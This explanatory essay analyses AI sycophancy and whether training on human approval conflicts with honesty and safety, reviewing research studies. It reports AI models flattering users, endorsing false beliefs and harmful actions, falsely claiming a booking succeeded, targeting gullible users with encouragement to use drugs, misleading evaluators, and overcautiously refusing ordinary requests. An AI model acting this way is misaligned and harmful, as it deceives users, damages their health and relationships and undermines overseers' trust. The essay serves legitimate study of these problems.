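Suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan for a coffee van, mentions that it took three months to write, and asks whether it is sound. The menu and costs are carefully worked out, but the sales forecast assumes 400 cups a day at a site where, according to the plan, only 300 people pass. The user clearly hopes to hear that the plan is good.

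### Tact, flattery and false agreement

*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of honesty from the philosopher Paul Grice. Under his maxim of Quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for. The table applies this standard to five responses to the coffee van plan.

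| Response | What the assistant tells the user | Does it breach honesty? |
|---|---|---|
| Tact | The menu and costs are well worked out, but the forecast needs more customers than pass the site. | No |
| Warranted agreement | The user is right that a van costs less to start than a café. | No |
| Flattery | This is an outstanding plan, ready for investors. | Yes, because the praise goes beyond what the plan supports |
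| Omission | The menu and costs are well worked out. | Not by Grice's maxim alone, but yes by a wider standard, since the user asked whether the plan is sound |
| False agreement | Yes, 400 cups a day is realistic. | Yes |

Grice's maxim refers to what the speaker believes, and it is controversial whether an assistant believes anything. A practical test that avoids this question is to give the assistant the same plan with no hint of who wrote it or what they hope to hear. If the assistant then calls the forecast impossible, but calls it realistic when the author is asking, the author's hopes have changed the content of the assessment. Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison and showed that assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to have written it. A tactful answer passes this test because it changes only the order, wording and emphasis, and the user still learns that the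 forecast is impossible.

Omission is harder to classify. If a user asks whether a plan is sound and the assistant describes only its strengths, the user will reasonably conclude that the plan has no serious flaw, even though every sentence in the response may be true. If the user had asked only for a spelling check, not mentioning the forecast would not mislead them, though a helpful assistant might mention the problem anyway. Vague hints fall between tact and omission. "You may want to revisit some of your assumptions" is true, but it may not lead the user to the one assumption that matters.

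Only flattery, false agreement and some omissions therefore count as evidence for the third premise. The results of several well-known experiments also include comforting or indirect language as sycophancy, so those cases need to be separated out before the results can support the premise.

### A model of polite speech

People often have to comment on work that another person has made and cares about. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues modelled this mathematically in *Polite Speech Emerges from Competing Social Goals* (2020). In their model, the speaker has three goals: to inform the listener, to make the listener feel good, and to appear to strike a certain balance between honesty and kindness. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues adapted the model to language models in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (2025), with the quality of the work on a scale from one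 to five stars.

In the model, the chance that the speaker chooses a remark u about work of true quality s is proportional to e^(α × U), where

U = ω_inf × ln P(s | u) + ω_soc × E(stars | u) + ω_pre × ln P(φ | u)

The first, informational term uses P(s | u), the probability the listener gives to the true rating after hearing the remark. The second, social term uses the average rating the listener would infer as a measure of how good the remark makes them feel. The third, presentational term uses P(φ | u), the probability that the listener attributes the balance φ to the speaker. φ is the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 for only wanting to be kind to 1 for only wanting to inform. The three weights ω add up to one. The higher α is, the more reliably the speaker picks the remark with the highest utility.

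Suppose the coffee van plan deserves two stars and the speaker wants to appear equally honest and kind. The weights are 0.3 for informing the user, 0.2 for making the user feel good and 0.5 for appearing honest and kind, and α is 3. The figures below for the user's reactions are hypothetical, whereas the full model derives them from the meanings of the words.

| Remark | Chance the user infers two stars | Average stars the user infers | Chance the user sees a balanced speaker | Utility | Chance the speaker chooses it |
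|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The plan is weak." | 50% | 1.6 | 10% | −1.04 | 7% |
| "The plan isn't ready yet." | 35% | 2.5 | 50% | −0.16 | 91% |
| "The plan is excellent." | 2% | 4.5 | 10% | −1.42 | 2% |

The hedged remark scores 0.3 × ln 0.35 + 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5, or −0.31 + 0.50 − 0.35. It scores highest because it is reasonably informative and makes the speaker look balanced. The blunt remark is slightly more informative but looks unkind, and the flattering one gives the user almost no information about the true rating.

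A speaker may flatter for two different reasons. If the weight on the user's feelings rises to 0.6 and the weights on the user's knowledge and on looking kind fall to 0.2 each, the speaker chooses "The plan is excellent" about 70 per cent of the time. A second speaker might care little about the user's feelings or knowledge (0.1 each) and mostly about looking kind (0.8). If the user would judge this speaker kind with a probability of 5 per cent after a blunt remark, 30 per cent after a hedged one and 70 per cent after a flattering one, the speaker flatters about 85 per cent of the time. The first speaker's motive is closer to what Schwartz calls benevolence, and the second's to what he calls face, the protection of one's own image. We can infer a speaker's weights from choices across many remarks and ratings, but not from a single flattering remark.

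The model has no rule against saying false things. False praise scores badly on the informational term, but enough weight on the other two terms will always make up for that. This makes the model useful for studying trade-offs, but it would poorly describe an assistant that treated honesty as a fixed limit.

In the original experiment by Yoon and colleagues, people who were trying to be both informative and kind tended to describe bad work indirectly. They might call a one-star cake "not amazing", which is true and still gives the baker a fair idea of what they thought. People with both aims often find a remark that partly satisfies each instead of lying.

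### What the model shows about assistants

Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same short stories about cakes, poems and presentations that people had read. Each story gave the speaker's real opinion as a star rating. The model chose one of eight remarks, which used four descriptive words and their negations. The researchers then worked out which weights best explained its choices.

They first tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Without special instructions, these models mostly projected an interest in informing the listener. This tendency was stronger in versions that reason before answering, with φ about 0.2 higher on average than in versions that do not. This is evidence against the idea that commercial assistants favour kindness by default, although the task was easy because the story stated what the speaker really thought. An assistant reading the coffee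 van plan would have to notice the flaw itself.

Instructions changed the models' choices in the same direction as people's, but by more. People projected a fairly even balance even when asked to be informative (φ = 0.49), compared with 0.37 when asked to be kind. When the researchers told the models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, all three companies' models moved towards low φ and a high weight on appearances, with low weights on informing the listener and on the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, and it resembles the second flatterer above, who mostly wants to look kind. But the researchers had asked for something close to flattery, so the result shows what the models do on request, not what preference training made them do.

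In a second experiment, the researchers trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta, each in four ways that combined one of two feedback sources with one of two methods. The feedback came from either HH-RLHF, the human comparisons in which Sharma and colleagues had found a preference for matching users' views, or UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that favours following instructions, truthfulness and honesty. The method was either PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, or DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons.

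As expected, training on UltraFeedback led models to put more weight on informing the listener, while training on HH-RLHF led them to put more weight on the listener's feelings. The training method made little difference to most of the weights, and most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the training method, since Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama throughout, and training on the same feedback did not make the two models converge.

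This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that training amplifies tendencies a model already has. It also weakens the case that approval alone decides how an assistant balances honesty and kindness. However, Alibaba and Meta had each already tuned their model to follow instructions, so some of the difference between the models may come from earlier feedback. The set-up may also partly explain the similarity between PPO and DPO, because the researchers made only one pass through the data with each method and used a reward model for PPO that was trained on parts of the same two datasets.

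### Training assistants to be warm

The polite-speech experiments tell a model the truth and test how it expresses it. A friendlier manner may also change which facts an assistant gets right, which would be more worrying. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

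The researchers collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses in them in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation. They told GPT-4o to keep the meaning and factual accuracy exactly the same, and checked a sample of 50. They then trained each model to imitate the warmer responses and compared it with the original on questions that had clear answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

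Training models to be warmer raised their error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates of 4 to 35 per cent depending on the task. The increase was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals.

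Only roughly four of those 11 points reflect agreement with the user's false belief, because the warm models were already 6.8 points worse on questions with neither a false belief nor any emotion. Warm training seems to cause the remaining errors even when the user hasn't expressed a false belief. In the coffee van example, a warm assistant might be more likely to accept the forecast because the user believes in it, but also more likely to miss the problem altogether.

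Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better, so the training procedure alone did not cause the effect. Warm responses were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and, except for the smallest Llama, broad knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

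Nobody rated any responses during the warm training, so the experiment does not show that approval caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty may often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from, or that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness at an earlier stage. Under the first explanation, the conflict would come from how people write, and preference training would only strengthen it. The second would support the third premise more directly. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because all five models had already received further training after learning to predict text.

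The results show only that one common way of making models warm makes them less accurate. Warmth differs from tact, so an assistant may still be able to tell the user kindly that 300 people will not buy 400 cups. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, but did not test this.

More recent chatbots still go along with false suggestions on some tasks. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, a 2026 study, tested five of them on 200 diagnostic questions each. With neutral prompts, they answered 53.5 to 65 per cent correctly. A misleading cue lowered accuracy by 8 to 14.5 percentage points, and an authoritative one by 19 to 32.5. Gemini's accuracy fell the most, from 65 to 32.5 per cent.

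These effects are large, but an assistant can defer to an authority for good reason and not just to please. A specialist's opinion is evidence, and a system that is right only 60 per cent of the time has some reason to take it seriously. If the user says, "I have run coffee vans for 20 years and 400 cups is normal", the assistant should give the claim some weight on questions it cannot settle, but not if the claim is inconsistent with the plan's own numbers. An experiment on false agreement is more convincing if the assistant had enough information to tell that the user was wrong, or if it answered correctly before the user objected.

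### Protecting the user's self-image

Many requests for advice contain no false statement for the assistant to endorse or correct. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, developed a test for such cases. They start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, meaning the self-image a person wants to maintain in company. Face here belongs to the user, unlike in Schwartz's theory, where it is the speaker's own. Cheng and colleagues call it social sycophancy when an assistant protects the user's face excessively, and they measure four forms of it:

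- Validation means affirming the user's feelings or point of view. The assistant might call it natural to be proud of the coffee van plan.
- Indirectness means hedging instead of giving clear guidance, as in the vague remark about assumptions.
- Framing means accepting a doubtful premise without question, for instance by explaining how to find investors for the plan as it stands.
- Moral sycophancy means siding with the user in a conflict whichever side the user is on.

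An assistant can validate a user and still be completely honest. Indirect wording is dishonest only if it hides the point, and accepting a user's doubtful assumption is similar to omission. Even high rates of validation and indirectness are therefore weak evidence for the third premise.

The researchers tested 11 models and used GPT-4o to label the responses, after checking its labels against those of three human annotators. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models were far more protective of users than the people who had answered the same requests. The models validated the user in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for people. They were indirect in 84 per cent, compared with 21 per cent, and accepted the user's framing in 88 per cent, compared with 60 per cent. The gap was smallest for accepting the user's framing, which is the closest of the three behaviours to dishonesty.

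A second set of 2,000 posts came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. In every post, readers had blamed the writer. The models still protected the writer's face 46 percentage points more often than the human comments did. This is stronger evidence because the readers had judged that criticism was warranted, although forum users reward harsh comments and may be an unusually blunt standard for comparison.

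To test moral sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts by people whom readers had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view. They asked the models to judge each version by answering only "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole". On average, the models answered "Not the Asshole" to both versions in 48 per cent of pairs. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 per cent for GPT-5, 40 per cent for GPT-4o and 68 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

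Models that clear both parties to a conflict have not necessarily learned to please the person asking, because a lenient judge would also clear both quite often. A model that ignored the story and cleared 70 per cent of all writers at random would clear both sides in 49 per cent of pairs. Researchers can separate leniency from pleasing by asking about the same conflict when the user is not involved.

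Cheng and colleagues did this as part of their search for remedies, by rewriting the posts in the third person. GPT-4o then cleared both parties in 35 per cent of pairs instead of 40, and Llama-3.3-70B in 68 per cent instead of 67. If the models had cleared users mainly because the users were asking about themselves, these rates should have fallen much further. Emotional validation of both sides in longer responses did fall sharply, from 69 to 29 per cent for GPT-4o and from 57 to 4 per cent for the Llama model. Comforting language therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the user is involved, and the verdict much less. (A third-person version still tells the story from one party's point of view, which could sway a judge who had no reason to please anyone.)

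*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found that 52 per cent of the stories retold from the other side had lost important details. If a retelling omits the wrongdoer's worst act, the wrongdoer may deserve a kinder verdict. Excluding the stories with missing details lowered the measured rate of moral sycophancy by 13 percentage points, although it remained substantial.

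Cheng and colleagues' analysis of preference data provides the most relevant result on human approval. They compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets and to 10,000 requests from HH-RLHF.

| | Advice requests: preferred | Advice requests: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
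| Accepting the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

Preferred responses were significantly more validating and more indirect, but no more likely to accept a doubtful framing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference data reward social sycophancy. This is true of validation and indirectness, which overlap most with tact, but they found no reward for accepting a doubtful framing, which most resembles dishonest omission. These raters seem to have liked a gentle manner without particularly liking responses that left mistaken assumptions alone. That fits better with the modest preference for inappropriate agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures imply than with a general preference for being misled.

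Assistants may also respond differently depending on how people reach them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran parts of ELEPHANT on four newer models through both the programming interfaces that researchers normally use and the apps and websites that the public uses. The public versions were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to 7.6 times as high. But DeepSeek's model cleared both parties to a moral conflict in 82 per cent of pairs through the programming interface and only 43 per cent through the public one. Companies often add instructions, safety systems or memory to their public products, and any of these could change the responses without further training on approval. A high rate of sycophancy in an app therefore does not directly measure what raters taught the model.

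### Whether preference training has to cost honesty

Experiments by Liu and colleagues count against a general conflict between pleasing people and being honest. Such a conflict should make models less honest as preference training makes them more pleasing. In the experiments, language models played a guide who helps tourists choose tasty mushrooms by telling them the value of one feature, such as "Spots are worth +1". Some true remarks are useless to the tourist, and some false ones lead to a better choice, so the researchers could score honesty and helpfulness separately.

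One study compared two models before and after preference training. For LLaMA 2 70B, the share of true remarks rose from 41 to 59 per cent and the share of helpful ones from 51 to 74 per cent. For Mixtral 8x7B, true remarks rose from 63 to 91 per cent and helpful ones from 61 to 72 per cent. Preference training therefore does not always conflict with honesty, and the third premise would be false if it claimed otherwise.

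The result is less reassuring when the models reason step by step before answering. After preference training, LLaMA 2's true remarks rose only from 56 to 57 per cent, while its helpful ones rose from 87 to 94 per cent. Mixtral's true remarks rose from 55 to 57 per cent and its helpful ones from 60 to 83 per cent. Reasoning made the preference-trained Mixtral more helpful but much less truthful than it was without reasoning, because it more often told tourists a useful falsehood. GPT-4 told the truth in essentially every case and was helpful about 90 per cent of the time, with or without reasoning. The models were poor at following instructions before training, so some of their improvement may reflect a better grasp of the task.

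In this experiment, a remark is helpful if it leads the tourist to pick a better mushroom, whether or not the tourist welcomes it. Similarly, a lie to the coffee van's owner that no van has ever made a profit at that site might be helpful because it would save the owner money, even though it would upset them. Liu and colleagues therefore show that preference training can make responses both more honest and more helpful, but they did not measure whether it also makes them more pleasing.

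The guide's task also differs from most requests for advice because the truth is easy to check: the prompt lists the value of every feature. Another paper from the same year, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen and colleagues, studied tasks in which checking is hard. People had only a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts or its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people that the answers were right, but not better at the tasks, and people accepted more of the wrong answers. They did so because the answers looked correct, not because they had asked for flattery or had a stake in them.

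The third premise therefore holds for honesty in some cases. People may approve of a false response more than a true one when the false one is more welcome or more convincing and they cannot easily see that it is false. In the coffee van example, a rater who compares 400 cups with 300 passers-by has good reason to prefer the tactful correction to the flattery. A rater who skims the plan may prefer the flattery, because it is warm and confident while the correction finds fault with three months of work.

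## When pleasing the user conflicts with avoiding harm

An assistant can harm a user without saying anything false. Suppose a user has taken a prescribed medicine for two years, feels well and dislikes the side effects. The user writes, "I'm stopping it tomorrow, and I just want someone to back me up." The assistant replies that the decision is the user's to make and that anyone would be tired of those side effects. Both statements may be true, but if the medicine is keeping the user well, the reply may help make them ill again. The third premise concerns safety as well as honesty, so it must also hold for responses like this one.

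### Harm to the user, harm to others, and annoyance

The supportive reply could harm the user months later, and it could harm other people too, for instance if the illness makes it dangerous for the user to drive. A more cautious assistant might say that the side effects sound hard to live with and suggest calling the doctor who prescribed the medicine before stopping it. The user may find this annoying, but a minute of annoyance is not a harm that matters here. If the user rated both replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the ratings would reflect the annoyance but not the illness.

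Supporting the user's plan is not always sycophantic either. If a user has already discussed the risks with a doctor, agreeing is warranted, because adults generally have the right to refuse treatment and the user may reasonably want encouragement instead of another warning. In the example, the assistant does not know whether the user has talked to anyone, so the harm comes mainly from not asking.

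### Why immediate approval misses delayed harm

Users who click thumbs-up usually do so within a minute or two of reading the response. A relapse might come half a year later, and few users would then go back to change their rating. If they complained in a new conversation, the developers would have difficulty connecting the complaint with the response that contributed to the problem.

The hypothetical figures below show how this can reverse the ranking of two responses. Each response goes to 100 users, and a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1.

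| | Supports stopping | Suggests calling the doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Users who click thumbs-up | 80 | 50 |
| Average immediate rating | +0.6 | 0 |
| Users who stop and relapse | 20 | 5 |
| Average if each relapse also counts as −10 | −1.4 | −0.5 |

Training on the immediate ratings would make the supportive response more common. The cautious response scores higher overall if a relapse counts as a loss of more than four points, but the developers have no figure for that loss to include in the reward.

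Immediate approval can still reflect later harm if the person judging foresees it. A paid rater who knows what the medicine does and has no personal stake in the answer might well prefer the cautious response. The user has the same chance to think ahead but less reason to, having already decided. Other people affected by the response don't rate it, so harm to them affects the reward only if the rater or user notices it and cares.

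### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when some users reward harmful responses. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety and that initially behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. The researchers trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated the process. They used a variant of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings without comparing two responses.

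| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for an urge such as drug use, theft or violence | Encourage the urge and not mention its consequences |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing about an error, which they could not see for themselves | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
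| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The conversation after they had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with their own position | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

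In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful responses, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate a difficult truth above encouragement to relapse into drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of easily influenced users in the therapy setting, down to 2 per cent. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and gave the rest appropriate advice. This also happened when no user was described as gullible, as long as something in the background information distinguished the two groups.

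A short calculation helps explain why so few users were enough. Suppose 2 users in 100 give +1 for encouragement and −1 for caution, and the other 98 do the opposite. If the model had to treat everyone alike, encouragement would average −0.96 and caution +0.96, so training would make the model cautious. But if users' messages reveal which group they belong to, the model can get +1 from everyone by encouraging the 2 and cautioning the 98, so the majority's good judgement doesn't protect the minority.

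This is a larger problem when the ratings come from users than when they come from paid raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its response, so training can only favour whatever works on raters in general. But when the user is the rater, the user's messages tell the model a good deal about who will judge its response.

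The remedies the researchers tried had mixed results. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model before training worked better in several settings. In the booking setting, however, the model trained on the filtered data stopped claiming false successes but more often talked users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2 per cent of users had rewarded harm in the therapy setting, the scores were the same as before training.

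These results depend on users the researchers set up to reward harm. The experiments show what training on such ratings can do, but not how many real people give them. The researchers describe the setting about trying something harmful as unrealistic. They did not attempt an experiment with real users, because it would have been costly and possibly unethical.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

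A few months later, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, partly on ratings from users, and withdrew it within days. The company's most detailed account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals combined, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they sometimes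 favour agreeable responses.

According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In one case that Bloomberg reported and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. A person who really had the disorder might have been pleased with the response and harmed by it.

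OpenAI had tested the update in four ways before releasing it:

- Automated evaluations of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none that could hold up a release measured sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, though they also included high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
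- Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The company had used approval both as a training signal and as evidence that the training had worked, but a test based on what users like will not reveal that a model has become too pleasing.

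OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after watching early use and feedback, it had concluded the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 post on the company's community forum).

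This is evidence for the third premise, but it is hard to say how much of the change came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the thumbs-up signal. People had liked the model in the trial, yet users soon complained about it in public, and the company counted user feedback among the signs that something was wrong. Someone can enjoy a flattering response and still object when they notice that the assistant flatters everyone. Public complaints therefore offer some correction, at least when the pattern is this obvious, but they would probably not have exposed a model that behaved badly with only 2 per cent of its users.

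### What people approve of after a quarrel

Myra Cheng, who also led the ELEPHANT study, measured approval and a possible harm in the same people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Each participant received either approval or disapproval of their behaviour in a conflict with someone else.

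In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a response that either took the writer's side or agreed with the readers. One of these experiments also varied whether the response sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds.

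The table gives the estimated effect of receiving approval instead of disapproval. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
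| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the response that made them less willing to apologise or make amends. In an exploratory analysis of the messages they wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of messages apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50 per cent after approval. Much of the potential harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who does not rate the response.

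Participants do not seem to have knowingly chosen flattery. They often described the approving AI as objective, fair or honest, and in the experiment that varied the source, approval had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. A warm tone did not significantly change how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The effect came from the verdict rather than the friendly wording, which supports the earlier distinction between tact and flattery.

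An important limitation of these experiments is that no group received a neutral response. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the article). The differences in the table could therefore come partly from disapproval making people doubt themselves. The researchers say they left out a neutral condition because participants often took neutral responses as approval.

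The missing comparison matters most in the live chat. The researchers had asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, and nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground. If so, approval did them no harm. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point because readers had already judged the writer to be in the wrong. But people have less at stake in an imagined quarrel, and all three experiments measured intentions, not what later happened to any relationship.

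The difference in rated quality was also strikingly small. In the live chat it was less than half a point, even though the other AI was instructed to treat the participant's conduct as morally unacceptable. A tactful response that recognised the participant's feelings and then explained the other person's side might have scored as well as the approving one, or better. Each participant saw only one kind of response, so the results do not show which kind raters would choose if they saw both, as they do in preference training.

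Cheng and colleagues also tested how 11 commercial and open models responded to 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent documents or copying a supervisor's signature onto new work. On average, the models endorsed the action in 47 per cent of the responses that explicitly took a position. The median model took a position on 1,432 of the statements, so explicit endorsements made up about a tenth of all responses, although some of the others may have given implicit support.

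Many of the harms are small. The Decoder, a technology news site, highlighted a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was wrong. GPT-4o answered no and praised the intention to clean up. The top-voted human answer on Reddit was that people should take their rubbish home.

### Logs from users who came to harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied much more serious harm in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, or whose families had reported it. Many came through a support group. One of the 19 died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The user developed a pseudoscientific theory in around half of them and discussed whether the AI was sentient in a similar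 number.

The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots said, and had a language model apply them to every message. The chatbot attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of its messages. It told one user that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. The researchers also found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4 per cent of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9 per cent.

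These cases show how harm can build up over a very long exchange even when no single response looks decisive. A rater who saw one message calling an idea promising might reasonably think it kind. But thousands of such messages could harm the user, and neither a thumbs-up nor a comparison of two responses would capture that cumulative effect.

The logs cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is, because the researchers selected people who had been harmed and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The logs are also not enough to establish that the chatbot caused the delusions, which would require at least a comparison with similar people who used chatbots without coming to harm. Even within a conversation, the direction of influence is unclear. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. Romantic messages may have kept people talking,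 or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to write and receive them.

The overall rate of sycophancy is also less informative than it seems. Moore and colleagues report it as over 70 per cent of chatbot messages in one place and over 80 per cent in another. Their category includes summarising what the user has just said, which occurs in 36.3 per cent of messages. This is not sycophantic in itself, since good listeners also do it. The language model that coded the messages agreed only moderately with human annotators. The logs also don't include how users rated the responses or how developers trained the models. They are therefore good evidence that agreeable responses can accompany severe harm, but not that approval produced those responses.

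### When approval rewards caution

People also disapprove of harmful responses, especially if someone asks them to look for harm. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF data, including a part that the analysis by Sharma and colleagues did not cover. For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. Training then treated the other response as the better one.

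Reward models trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would have been right about half the time, so these models systematically preferred the wrong response. This makes sense for a request to plan a robbery, where the more helpful response is usually also the more harmful one.

Approval and safety conflicted in these data, but both sides of the conflict came from human judgements. The crowdworkers gave opposite verdicts depending on what Anthropic had asked them to look for. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to favour help with ordinary requests and polite refusal of harmful ones. The resulting assistants were far harder to provoke into harmful responses than those trained on helpfulness alone. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the same project, also reports that the model trained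 on both was significantly more harmless.

Training on judgements of harm can also go too far. At an earlier stage, many of Bai and colleagues' models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers blamed this on too much training for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on harmful requests. Because crowdworkers had always picked the worse response, the data also gave little guidance on how to respond well to a dangerous request, for instance by explaining the danger and trying to change the user's mind. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

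In the case of the prescribed medicine, the balance between the two kinds of judgement could decide the outcome. Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness as users see it, another scores harmlessness, and the developers train the assistant on a weighted average of the two scores. The scores are again hypothetical.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average with 90% weight on helpfulness | With equal weights | With 10% weight on helpfulness |
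|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports stopping | 2.0 | −2.0 | **1.60** | 0.00 | −1.60 |
| Suggests calling the doctor and explains why | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.45 | **1.25** | 1.05 |
| Refuses to discuss medicines | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | **1.25** |

Every number in the table could come from human approval, yet the highest-scoring response (in bold) ranges from reckless to useless. The third premise therefore cannot mean that approval always works against safety. The premise is most plausible when the harm comes later or falls on someone else, and when nobody has asked the person judging to consider that harm, as with a thumbs-up button that records only whether the user liked the response.

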